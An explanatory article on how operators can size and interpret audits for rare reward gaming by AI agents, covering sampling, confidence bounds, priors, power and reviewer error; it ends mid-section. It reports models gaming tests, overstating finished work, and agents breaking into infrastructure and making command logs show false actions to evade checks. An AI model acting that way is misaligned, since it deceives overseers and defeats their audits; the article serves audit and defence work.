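# Detecting Rare Reward Gaming with a Limited Audit Budget: Sample Sizes, Sampling Schemes and Their Biases

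## Rare reward gaming and the audit that looks for it

Reward gaming occurs when an AI model scores well on a measured reward or check without doing what the people who set the task intended. Researchers also call it reward hacking or specification gaming, and people who run capability tests often call it cheating. It arises because developers train and test models against stand-ins for what they want, and a model can satisfy a stand-in without meeting the goal. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, lists familiar stand-ins: user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests for working code.

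*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) used a coding case in which gaming is easy to recognise. A model receives a Python problem and a set of unit tests, each of which runs the model's program on a known input and compares the result with an expected output. In one test, the expected output is wrong. The model has three tries, sees the expected and actual outputs after each, and may give up by entering a bail-out command. A correct program fails the faulty test, so a program that passes every test must contain something written to pass that test rather than to solve the problem, such as a special case that returns the wrong answer for that one input. The researchers count such a program as gamed.

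They can do this automatically because they know which test is wrong. The operator of a deployed coding agent doesn't know this, and often has no score to consult besides the tests, which honest and gamed patches both pass. Asking the model is easy but unreliable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, described it as wrong less than half the time, and often left it out of their written reasoning. A second model can judge the outputs, but measuring how often it errs requires cases with known answers. METR (2025), an independent evaluator of AI models, noted that public data of this kind was missing for realistic agent work, and released 10,919 labelled transcripts to help fill the gap. For an operator's own traffic, each trustworthy verdict still requires a review,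 which is a careful examination of one output to decide whether it was gamed. The audit budget is the number of reviews an operator can carry out.

Verdicts about which attempts were gamed can greatly change an estimate of a model's ability. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 and estimated its time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which a model succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when gamed attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these numbers robust.

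An auditor also has to define "intended" before counting anything. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, re-ran a test in which OpenAI's Astra model plays chess under a prompt saying that the test measures "your ability to play chess". In all 20 games the model used a chess engine and did not disclose it. A reviewer would count all 20 games as gaming if "your ability" means the model's own thinking, but none if it includes the available tools. When Hoang replaced "ability" with "own reasoning", engine use fell to 1 game in 10, which suggests that much of the original engine use came from the model's reading of an ambiguous instruction rather than disregard for a clear one. This is one small experiment on one prompt, but without a written rule for borderline cases, a measured rate will depend partly on who reviews them.

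The rule also has to settle whether failed attempts count. Rogero reports that Anthropic documented two successful and sixteen failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 to recover the answers to BrowseComp, a test of web research. Under the definition above, only the two successful attempts are reward gaming, since a failed attempt earns no score. AISI counts all attempts, so its figures measure something slightly different. Neither definition requires proof of deceptive intent, which reviewers could rarely supply.

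### Finding, estimating and bounding

An auditor may want to know whether there is any gaming (finding), how much there is (estimating), or whether there is less than some limit (bounding). A sample that works well for one of these purposes can be nearly useless for another.

Finding gaming takes only one confirmed case, so the auditor should look wherever gaming seems most likely, and the sample need not resemble ordinary traffic. To estimate the rate of gaming, the auditor must know each output's chance of selection and have enough gamed outputs in the sample for the count to be reasonably stable. An audit that finds three cases could easily have found one or five. Bounding the rate also requires known chances of selection, but it can succeed without finding any cases. The auditor must review enough outputs that, if gaming occurred at the upper limit, at least one case would very probably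 have appeared. A clean audit, in which reviewers judge no output to be gamed, provides no cases to someone looking for them but is the best possible result for bounding the rate.

Two OpenAI studies show how much the sample size for finding a behaviour can differ from the sample size for bounding its rate, even when the rate is the same. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) graded new model replies to roughly 100,000 public conversations. They note that a behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of that size. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) wanted to conclude that no new type of misbehaviour reached about 0.003% of the ChatGPT traffic they studied. They assumed that their procedure would reliably notice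 a type only if it occurred at least ten times, allowed for up to ten unknown types, and limited the total chance of missing any of them to 5%. They used about 700,000 conversations, seven times as many as the first study.

### The unit and the population

A gaming rate is the fraction of units in a population that show reward gaming, so it means little until the auditor has defined the unit and the population. The unit is what a reviewer judges, such as a single turn in a conversation, a whole session, or one submitted patch. The population is the full set of units that the rate describes.

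Suppose a model games 0.1% of its turns and a session has 50 turns. If turns are independent, meaning that gaming in one makes gaming in another neither more nor less likely, the chance that a session contains at least one gamed turn is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^50 ≈ 0.049,

or about 4.9%. Independence is a strong assumption. If the model games either every turn of a session or none, only 0.1% of sessions are affected. If no session ever contains two gamed turns, the figure is 5%. The same per-turn rate is compatible with anything in between, so an auditor who needs a rate per session should review sessions.

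The choice of population can change the measured rate just as much. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, compares three audits of Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity exercises. The US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs, the Meerkat study found it in 3.4% of successful traces, and Kouremetis found it in 37.1% of passes. Kouremetis treats the last figure as the ground truth. But the audits use different denominators, and very probably differ in the models covered and the thoroughness of the search, so the gap is a poor measure of how much the earlier auditors missed. The denominator also matters within Kouremetis's own data. Models passed 41.5% of the time on average and passed without cheating 26.1% of the time, so cheated passes were 37.1% of all passes but 15.4% of all runs.

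Published rates of reward gaming and closely related behaviour therefore vary enormously. The AISI percentages below come from The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

| Date | Behaviour | Rate | Unit and population | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 claims to be working in the background when it is not | 8.3 per 100,000 | Assistant turns in filtered ChatGPT traffic | Williams and colleagues |
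| July 2026 | Five models attempt to cheat | 7.8% to 14.1%, depending on the model | Whole runs on AISI's cyber tests, 475 per model | The Next Web |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 retrieves a known solution instead of deriving one | 63% | Successful resolutions on SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark | Rogero |
| June 2025 | Reward hacking under five wordings of the prompt | 70% to 95% | METR test runs | Rogero |

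The highest of these rates is roughly ten thousand times the lowest, and most of that difference probably has little to do with one model being more honest than another. Test designers choose hard tasks, some of which have no honest solution, while most chat turns offer nothing to game. The rate also depends on the behaviour being measured. In the same ChatGPT traffic, Williams and colleagues measured 35.2 cases per 100,000 turns of calculator hacking (using the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search) and 259.1 of claiming to have finished work that was unfinished. Models do differ on a common set of tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% to 62.8% of runs in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. All of these figures are also affected by the errors of the judge that produced them, and AISI presents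 its own as lower bounds.

An operator who uses one of these rates has to check what the study excluded. Williams and colleagues excluded enterprise customers, conversations with file attachments, API traffic and all use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Their ChatGPT rates are therefore good evidence about ordinary chat but weak evidence about a coding agent, whose work consists largely of passing checks. For coding agents, the operator can use studies of real coding sessions. Rogero reports that in one such study, by Transluce from August 2026, nearly 2% of sessions contained severe cases of overstating success or weakening oversight.

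### How much gaming is tolerable

Bounding needs a limit, and the limit should come from the harm that gaming does. Let V be the number of outputs in a period, h the average harm from one gamed output, and L the total harm the operator is prepared to accept over that period. The tolerable rate is then

L / (V × h).

Suppose an agent produces 1,000,000 outputs a month, and each gamed output costs $50 on average to discover and repair. An operator that can accept $50,000 a month in such costs can accept 1,000 gamed outputs, or 1 in 1,000. If the volume grows tenfold and the acceptable loss stays the same, the tolerable rate falls to 1 in 10,000. A rate of 35.2 per 100,000 amounts to 352 cases in a million outputs, so a rate that sounds negligible may not be.

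The average h should allow for the chance that a later check catches the problem before it does damage. Its accuracy also depends on the guess about the worst cases. If one kind of gaming cost $50 million each time, the same formula would give a tolerable rate of one in a billion, far lower than any sampling audit could verify. Williams and colleagues give the less extreme example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a sample of 1 million would most likely miss (the chance of seeing it is about 10%). It makes sense to set separate tolerable rates for nuisances and serious harm, and to rely on something other than random review for serious harm. L is a judgement about acceptable loss and cannot be derived from statistics. The operator should set it before seeing any results, to avoid the temptation to adjust it to fit them.

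### The statistical vocabulary

A random sample is selected by chance, with a known probability for each output. In the simplest kind, every output in the population has the same chance of selection. The latest 3,000 outputs are not a random sample, nor are the 3,000 that drew complaints.

If an auditor repeated the same audit many times on the same month of outputs, drawing a fresh sample each time, the estimated rates would vary. Variance measures how widely these estimates scatter around their average, and bias is the difference between that average and the true rate. Reviewing more outputs reduces the variance but doesn't change the bias. For example, reviewers who always overlook a certain trick will also overlook it in the additional outputs.

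The auditor computes an upper bound from the sample, using a rule chosen so that, if the sampling were repeated many times, the bound would fall below the true rate in at most a stated share of repetitions, usually 5%. This guarantee describes how the rule performs over many repetitions. The auditor usually won't learn whether a particular bound is below the true rate.

Power is the probability that an audit reaches the right result at a given gaming rate. The 95% in Sheahan and Carroll's calculation is the power to find a behaviour whose true rate is 0.003%. For an audit that bounds the rate, power is the probability that the upper bound is below the tolerable rate if the true rate is below it. This probability depends heavily on how far the true rate is below the tolerable rate.

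### A running example

This invented example uses round numbers to make the arithmetic easy to follow. A coding agent produces 1,000,000 outputs a month. The unit is one output, and the population is all of the month's outputs, whether or not they passed their tests. The operator can review 3,000 of them, or 0.3%, and has set the tolerable rate at 1 in 1,000. A monitor, an automatic judge that is usually a language model, gives every output a suspicion score and flags the 2% that score above a chosen cut-off.

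| | Outputs | Gaming rate | Gamed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 4% | 800 |
| Unflagged | 980,000 | 0.02% | 196 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.0996% | 996 |

The auditor sees the monitor's flags and the number of outputs on each side of the cut-off, but has to audit outputs to learn the gaming rates and the counts of gamed outputs.

If the operator spends the whole budget on a random sample and reviewers make no mistakes, the sample will contain three gamed outputs on average, and about one time in twenty it will contain none. If the operator spends it on randomly chosen flagged outputs instead, reviewers will find about 120, which gives engineers far more to study. But those 120 are 4% of the outputs reviewed, and reporting 4% as the agent's gaming rate would overstate it by a factor of forty. The 196 unflagged cases, a fifth of all the gaming, would also have no chance of selection.

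Bounding is also hard here because the true total, 996, is just below the tolerable total of 1,000. With so small a margin, an audit of 3,000 outputs has almost no power to show that the agent is within its limit.

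## How many randomly chosen outputs to review

Suppose a model games a share p of its outputs, and an auditor picks n of them at random. Each pick is honest with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n are honest is

(1 − p)^n.

At a gaming rate of 1 in 1,000, a sample of 500 outputs is clean about 61% of the time, so a clean audit of that size is no reason to doubt the rate. A sample of 3,000 is clean only about 5% of the time. By convention, auditors treat 5% as unlikely enough to reject a rate, so the upper bound after n clean reviews is the value of p that solves

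(1 − p)^n = 0.05,

which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Solving for n instead gives the number of clean reviews needed to rule out a chosen rate:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.001 the answer is 2,994.2, so the auditor needs 2,995 clean reviews. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same number for a different problem, measuring how often a detector of AI-written text flags human writing as AI-written. The numbers match because the calculation does not depend on what the reviewers are looking for.

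The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p, so the bound is close to 3/n. This approximation, called the rule of three, is more accurate for larger samples: after 10 clean reviews it gives 30% where the exact bound is 26%, but after 3,000 it gives 0.1% where the exact bound is 0.0998%.

The rule became popular in medicine. Louis published it for statisticians in 1981, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand published it in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* One of their examples is a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging. The old agent caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one had caused none in 167. The bound is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's known rate, so the absence of reactions was not evidence that the new agent was safer. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues later recommended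 the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), because some surgeons were reporting zero mortality from keyhole operations.

| Gaming rate to rule out | Clean reviews needed, 95% confidence | Clean reviews needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 500 | 1,497 | 2,301 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
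| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Testing a limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many reviews. The coding agent's operator, with 3,000 reviews a month, has just enough to test a limit of 1 in 1,000 in a month, but would need ten months of clean reviews to test 1 in 10,000. Moving from 95% to 99% confidence takes about 50% more reviews. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applied this kind of arithmetic to eight published suites of safety tests and found them large enough for common harms but orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones. AdvBench, for instance, has 520 prompts, so a clean run on it rules out a rate of 1% but not 0.5%.

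Many programs report a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% error probability between an upper and a lower limit, so their upper limit for a clean audit is higher than the one-sided bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses this form, and its formula for a sample with no harmful outputs uses half the one-sided bound's error probability. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is then about 3.69 divided by the number of reviews, rather than 3.00 divided by that number, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,688 clean reviews. The one-sided bound is the right one for an operator who only wants to know whether the rate is too high, because that operator doesn't need the lower limit.

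### Sampling without replacement

The formula assumes that every pick has the same chance of being gamed, as if the auditor returned each output to the pile before drawing the next. In practice nobody reviews the same output twice. If a population of N outputs contains D gamed ones, the chance that n different outputs are all honest is

C(N − D, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Bounds built on this distribution, the hypergeometric, are tighter, as *Confidence bounds for the mean of a bounded population* points out. A close approximation to the number of clean reviews needed is

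n ≈ (1 − 0.05^(1/D)) × (N − (D − 1)/2).

For the coding agent, N is 1,000,000 and D is 1,000, which gives 2,990 reviews instead of 2,995. With the same ratio of D to N, a population of 20,000 needs 2,781 reviews and one of 5,000 needs 2,253. The percentage saved is roughly half the percentage of the population that the auditor reviews, so it's hardly worth calculating until the percentage reviewed reaches about 10%.

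The total number of outputs does matter for the bottom row of the table, which calls for 2,995,731 reviews when a month has only 1,000,000 outputs. If just one of those N outputs is gamed, a random sample of n misses it with probability 1 − n/N. Reducing that probability to 5% requires reviewing 950,000 of the million outputs.

The correction also limits the claim to outputs the agent has already produced. An operator may care more about the agent's tendency to game, which will affect next month's outputs too. To estimate that tendency, the operator would treat all of the past month's outputs as a sample and use the uncorrected formula.

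### What the bound does not mean

The upper bound is a poor estimate of the gaming rate. After 3,000 clean reviews it is 0.0998%, but a rate that high would produce a clean audit only one time in twenty, and much lower rates fit the result better. An estimate of zero is hard to believe. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* (Quigley, Revie and Dawson) suggests 2/(5n), which minimises the largest expected error. That gives 0.013% here, about a seventh of the bound. Another common method is to assume that the next review would have found a case, which gives 1/(n + 1), or 0.033%. *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial* (Scholz, 2007) considers this estimate somewhat cautious but not unreasonable, and calculates that it has only 63% confidence as an upper bound.

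Using an upper bound in place of a best estimate can make a calculation less cautious. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe a screening programme in which Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negatives. With the upper bound of 3/13,000 as the test's false-positive rate, the chance that she had the disorder was 1.8%. With their best estimate of 1 in 14,000, it was 5.3%. In the same way, an auditor who uses an upper bound for a monitor's false-positive rate will understate the chance that a flagged output is gamed.

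A clean audit also doesn't make it 95% probable that this particular model's rate is below the bound, because the 95% describes how the procedure performs over many audits. *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* quotes a statistics textbook's explanation that other information may suggest a particular estimate is closer to the truth, or further from it, than the procedure's average record implies. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every agent an operator audits has a gaming rate just above 1 in 1,000. About one audit in twenty will still be clean, and the bound will be too low in all of those. To attach a probability to a particular model, an auditor needs some view of which rates were plausible before the audit.

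People also misread the rule of three as a forecast of at most three cases in the next n outputs. The rule limits the average number of cases to three, and the actual count can be higher than the average. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, put the confidence in that forecast between 87.5% and 93.75%, and suggest a "Rule of Four" for future counts. Under their approach, if all rates were equally plausible at the outset, then after 3,000 clean reviews the chance that the next 3,000 will also be clean is only 50%. An operator who finds no gamed outputs one month and one the next therefore has little reason to conclude that the agent has changed.

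Everything above assumes that outputs are independent and that reviewers miss no gamed ones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) gives a similar warning about certificates for agents that carry out many-step tasks. It says the main risk is that the certificates will be misused as unconditional safety claims, because audits do not test the assumptions behind them. An auditor should also publish the number of gamed outputs found and the number of outputs reviewed, since "0%" may be rounded. One gamed output in 3,000 is 0.03%, which rounds to 0.0%, but finding one instead of none raises the upper bound by more than half. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which examined AI developers' published safety results, notes that a reported 0% doesn't establish a count of zero without a denominator or a rounding rule.

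### Bayesian answers, and the argument over priors

In a Bayesian analysis, the auditor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible gaming rates, and updates it with the audit data to get a posterior. The usual prior for a yes-or-no event is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), where a and b can be read as the numbers of gamed and honest outputs seen before the audit. After n reviews that find no gaming, the posterior is Beta(a, b + n). Its mean is a/(a + b + n), and the gaming rate has a 95% probability, given the prior, of lying below its 95th percentile.

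The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. Its 95% limit is almost exactly 3/(n + 1), as Jovanovic and Levy showed in 1997, so it reproduces the rule of three while allowing the probability statement that the ordinary bound doesn't. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), comes from a general mathematical rule for choosing priors and puts more weight near 0 and 100%. After 3,000 clean reviews, the results are:

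| Prior | Average gaming rate | 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.033% | 0.100% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 0.017% | 0.064% |
| "Neutral", Beta(1/3, 1/3) | 0.011% | 0.049% |
| Informed, Beta(1, 999) | 0.025% | 0.075% |
| Informed, Beta(1/2, 499.5) | 0.014% | 0.055% |

The first three priors are all meant to express ignorance, yet their limits differ by a factor of two. A larger audit lowers all the limits but doesn't bring their ratios closer to one, as more data normally would. This is because, when the sample contains no cases, each limit equals a constant divided by n, and the prior sets the constant. To get the limit below 1 in 1,000, an auditor with a uniform prior needs about 2,995 clean reviews, roughly a thousand more than the 1,920 or so needed with a Jeffreys prior.

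Statisticians disagree about which default prior to use. Tuyl and colleagues favour the uniform prior, partly because it agrees with the rule of three. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, objects that the uniform prior pushes estimates upwards when cases are few. After a single case in a large sample, it puts about 74% of the probability above the observed rate. Kerman's neutral prior, Beta(1/3, 1/3), splits the probability about evenly on either side of the observed rate. But when an audit finds no cases, the observed rate is zero and no rate can lie below it, so this main argument for the neutral prior doesn't apply.

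Winkler and colleagues reject the search for a default prior because all of these symmetric priors give even odds that the rate is above 50%, which nobody believes about a rare event. They would rather the analyst state what is known. For the contrast agent, they took the old agent's rate of 0.15% as the prior average, judged it 95% likely that the new agent's rate was below 0.75%, and fitted a beta distribution to both. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% limit was 0.11%, a sixteenth of the rule of three's 1.8%, and most of that difference came from the prior.

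The informed priors in the table both have a mean of 1 in 1,000, which an operator might choose for a new version of an agent whose predecessor gamed at about that rate. Using Beta(1, 999) is like having already done about a thousand reviews, and it reduces the number of clean reviews needed from 2,995 to 1,996. Beta(1/2, 499.5) has the same mean but gives a limit more than a quarter lower than Beta(1, 999) does. This illustrates Winkler and colleagues' criticism of Jovanovic and Levy, who allowed informed priors but fixed the first parameter, a, at 1. Surprisingly, Beta(1, 999) also gives a higher limit than the Jeffreys prior, which is meant to carry little information.

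Some analysts also want to allow for a rate of exactly zero, which has no probability under a beta distribution, so they give zero its own share of the prior. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2024), in *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference*, trace this idea to Jeffreys, more than a century ago, and propose a variant. If half the prior sits on exactly zero and the other half is uniform, 3,000 clean reviews make it 99.97% probable that the agent never games. Most of that confidence comes from using a uniform prior as the alternative, because it puts most of its weight on rates of tens of percent, which the clean audit rules out. An exact zero deserves little prior weight for coding agents, because so much gaming has been recorded in other models.

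The choice of method should probably depend on how the result will be used. An operator planning next month's repair costs needs the average, and an honest informed prior will improve that estimate. Such a prior is harder to defend in a bound meant to convince a customer or a regulator. If the prior is worth a thousand reviews, the outsider has to take a third of the evidence on trust, and a newly trained model may behave quite differently from its predecessor. The one-sided exact bound, or the uniform prior that nearly matches it, avoids this dispute.

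### When the audit finds gaming

The same reasoning covers an audit that finds k gamed outputs. The upper bound is now the rate at which a count of k or fewer would have a probability of 5%:

P(0 cases) + P(1 case) + … + P(k cases) = 0.05,

where the probability of exactly i cases is C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i). Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934, and with k = 0 it reduces to the formula for a clean audit. Scholz shows that a spreadsheet can solve it in one step, as the 95% point of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. For rare events the bound is again close to a fixed number divided by n.

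| Gamed outputs found | Numerator | Upper bound after 3,000 reviews | Reviews needed to rule out 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.100% | 2,995 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 0.158% | 4,742 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 0.210% | 6,294 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 0.258% | 7,752 |

Finding a single case raises the bound by 58%. *First time seeing a rare event* gets a similar numerator, 4.7, from a Jeffreys prior, though for the upper end of a two-sided interval. Nazeri and colleagues saw similar jumps when they sampled replies to one prompt at two settings of a model's randomness. The interval narrowed steadily at the lower setting, where they saw no harmful replies, but jumped with each of the four they saw at the higher setting. An auditor who plots the bound as reviews come in should expect such jumps and shouldn't read them as changes in the model.

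The textbook formula for an interval, the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, is unsafe here because it assumes that the count follows a bell curve, and counts near zero do not. If an audit finds no cases, the standard error is zero, so the formula gives an upper bound of 0%. With three cases in 3,000, it gives 0.195%, while the exact bound is 0.258%. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies the reliability of control policies trained by trial and error, rejects the formula for this reason and uses Clopper-Pearson.

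Exact bounds also have a drawback: they guarantee at least 95% coverage at every possible rate, so at most rates their coverage exceeds 95% and they are wider than necessary. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes this as a trade-off and notes that some regulators insist on exact intervals anyway. With other methods, coverage varies above and below 95%. Scholz prefers the exact bound for accidents and defects, where erring on the side of caution does little harm, and the same argument applies to gaming. In the running example, no audit of 3,000 outputs can produce an upper bound below 0.0998%, and the agent's true rate is 0.0996%, so for this agent the bound has 100% coverage.

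Finding a gamed output means that the audit has failed to show compliance, but not that the agent is over its limit. To show that the agent is over, the auditor needs a lower bound on the gaming rate above 1 in 1,000, which takes at least seven gamed outputs in 3,000 reviews. A count from one to six shows neither, and the coding agent will produce such a count about 92% of the time.

### Power and the number of cases to allow

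A model passes an audit when the upper bound falls below the tolerable rate. The sample sizes above keep the chance of passing a model that is exactly at the tolerable rate to 5%, but they offer no protection to good models. Take an agent that games 1 output in 2,000, half the tolerable rate. It passes a 2,995-review audit only if all the reviews are clean, and the chance of that is

(1 − 0.0005)^2,995 ≈ 0.22.

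So the audit fails this compliant agent more than three times out of four. Even an agent at a tenth of the tolerable rate passes only 74% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, the true rate has to be about 1 in 13,400. If the auditor raises the confidence level to 99% and still allows no cases, the audit needs 4,603 reviews, and the agent at half the tolerable rate passes only 10% of the time.

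The remedy is to review more outputs and let a model pass even if a few of them are gamed. The table gives the chance of passing at three true rates of gaming. Every row is designed so that a model that games 1 in 1,000 outputs passes 5% of the time.

| Gamed outputs allowed | Reviews | True rate 1 in 2,000 | True rate 1 in 5,000 | True rate 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 55% | 74% |
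| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 75% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 39% | 87% | 97% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 46% | 93% | 99% |
| 12 | 19,439 | 82% | over 99% | over 99% |

Each row shows a power curve, the chance of passing as a function of the true rate. A steeper curve separates good models from bad ones more cleanly but requires more reviews. If no gamed outputs are allowed, a single unlucky draw can make a good model fail. Allowing three reduces the effect of luck, but an agent whose true rate is half the limit still fails more often than it passes. Giving that agent an 82% chance of passing takes more than six months of the running example's review budget.

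Whether the extra reviews are worthwhile depends on the cost of wrongly failing a good model, such as a delayed release or needless retraining. Suppose the operator expects a true rate of about 1 in 10,000. Allowing one gamed output instead of none takes 1,747 more reviews and reduces the chance of a wrongful failure by about 18 percentage points. This is worthwhile if a wrongful failure costs more than about 10,000 reviews. Allowing three instead of one takes another 3,010 reviews and reduces the chance by about 7 more points, which is worthwhile only if a wrongful failure costs more than 40,000 reviews.

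The operator has to set the number of gaming cases allowed before the audit begins. An auditor who allows none at first, but extends the sample to 4,742 outputs after finding one, gives bad models two chances to pass. This raises the pass rate of a model that games exactly 1 in 1,000 outputs from 5% to 7.6%.

If the budget can't grow, the operator can relax the limit. An audit that allows up to three gamed outputs in 3,000 reviews supports an upper bound of 0.258%, or about 1 in 390. The coding agent would pass that audit roughly 65% of the time, compared with 5% under the original limit. The usefulness of this weaker bound depends on whether 2,580 gamed outputs a month would be acceptable.

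Low power also makes a clean audit weaker evidence. Kaur measures evidence by a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result at an unacceptable rate divided by its probability at an acceptable one. A ratio of 1 would mean no evidence. For rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the ratio is 0.77 after 520 clean trials and about 0.22 (0.05/0.22) after 2,995. The larger clean audit therefore raises the odds of the better rate over the worse one by a factor of about 4.5. That is useful evidence, but weaker than "95% confidence" suggests to most people, because even an agent at the better rate would have only a 22% chance of producing a clean audit.

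Kaur also points out that a single failure can be evidence in a model's favour if several would be expected at the worse rate. Finding exactly one gamed output in 2,995 reviews is 2.2 times as likely if the agent games 1 in 2,000 outputs as if it games 1 in 1,000. The result therefore favours the lower rate, even though the agent has failed the audit. An operator who retrains a model because of one case needs a reason other than the count, such as how serious the case was.

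### Comparing two models

Operators often want to know whether a new model games less than the old one. This takes far more reviews than checking one model against a limit, because both rates are uncertain and the auditor is looking for a difference between two noisy counts. For rare events, the number of reviews needed per model is approximately

n ≈ 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference between identical models to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. To tell a gaming rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%, the auditor needs about 23,500 reviews of each model, or 47,000 in all. That is nearly 16 months of the running example's budget. The samples would contain about 24 gamed outputs from one model and 47 from the other.

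Larger differences take far fewer reviews to detect. Telling a rate of 0.1% from 0.5% takes about 2,900 reviews per model, and telling it from 1% takes about 1,100. Smaller differences soon require an impractical number of reviews. Telling 0.1% from 0.15% takes about 78,000 per model. An operator who splits one month's 3,000 reviews evenly between two models has at best about a 10% chance of noticing that one games twice as often as the other.

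It is easy to read too much into small counts. Suppose auditors review 3,000 outputs from each of two models and find no gaming in the first and three cases in the second. If the true rates were equal, each case would be equally likely to come from either model, so all three would come from the same model one time in four. If one model has no cases, the difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only when the other has at least six.

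## Correcting for reviewers and monitors that make mistakes

The calculations so far assume that every review is correct. Real reviewers, whether people or language models, sometimes miss gamed outputs and sometimes flag honest ones. Misses make a clean audit less reassuring, and when gaming is rare, false positives can outnumber the real cases many times over. An auditor needs to measure the two error rates separately, because overall accuracy doesn't show either one. If 1 in 1,000 outputs is gamed, a judge that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate but misses every gamed output.

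### Missed cases

Recall is the share of gamed outputs that a reviewer catches. If the gaming rate is p and recall is r, each reviewed output has a probability rp of being gamed and caught, so all n reviews come back clean with probability

(1 − rp)^n.

This is the earlier formula with rp in place of p. A clean audit therefore gives an upper bound on rp, and dividing that bound by r gives an upper bound on the gaming rate of approximately 3/(rn).

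One estimate of r comes from *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), a benchmark that gives coding agents easy opportunities to game their tests. GPT-5, acting as judge, missed 2 of 12 gamed runs, a recall of 83.3%. The table shows how this and other values of recall affect a clean audit.

| Recall | Upper bound after 3,000 clean reviews | Clean reviews needed to rule out 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
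| 100% | 0.100% | 2,995 |
| 83.3% | 0.120% | 3,594 |
| 50% | 0.200% | 5,990 |
| 20% | 0.499% | 14,978 |

Twelve cases are too few to estimate recall precisely, as the exact 95% interval runs from 52% to 98%. An auditor who wants 95% confidence overall could allow a 2.5% chance of error in the lower limit for recall and 2.5% in the upper bound on the gaming rate. Ruling out a gaming rate of 1 in 1,000 would then take about 7,150 clean reviews, twice as many as if recall were known to be 83.3%.

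Average recall also depends on the kinds of gaming an agent does. Suppose half of an agent's gaming is crude and reviewers catch 95% of it, while the other half is skilful and they catch 20%. Average recall is then 57.5%. If the developer trains away all the crude gaming, recall falls to 20% even though the reviewers are as good as before. An auditor who still uses 57.5% will report an upper bound about a third as high as it should be.

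Auditing can itself cause this kind of shift. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) uses an economic model of agents that know how they will be audited, and finds that stronger auditing makes the remaining violations better hidden. The result is theoretical, but Gans and Holden connect it to an incident in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. The agents expected a check on how they had obtained their answers, and some developed ways to make a log of their commands appear to show different actions. A reviewer who relied on such a log would have very low recall for those cases.

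### False positives

The false-positive rate f is the share of honest outputs that a reviewer wrongly judges to be gamed. The share of flags that are correct is

rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

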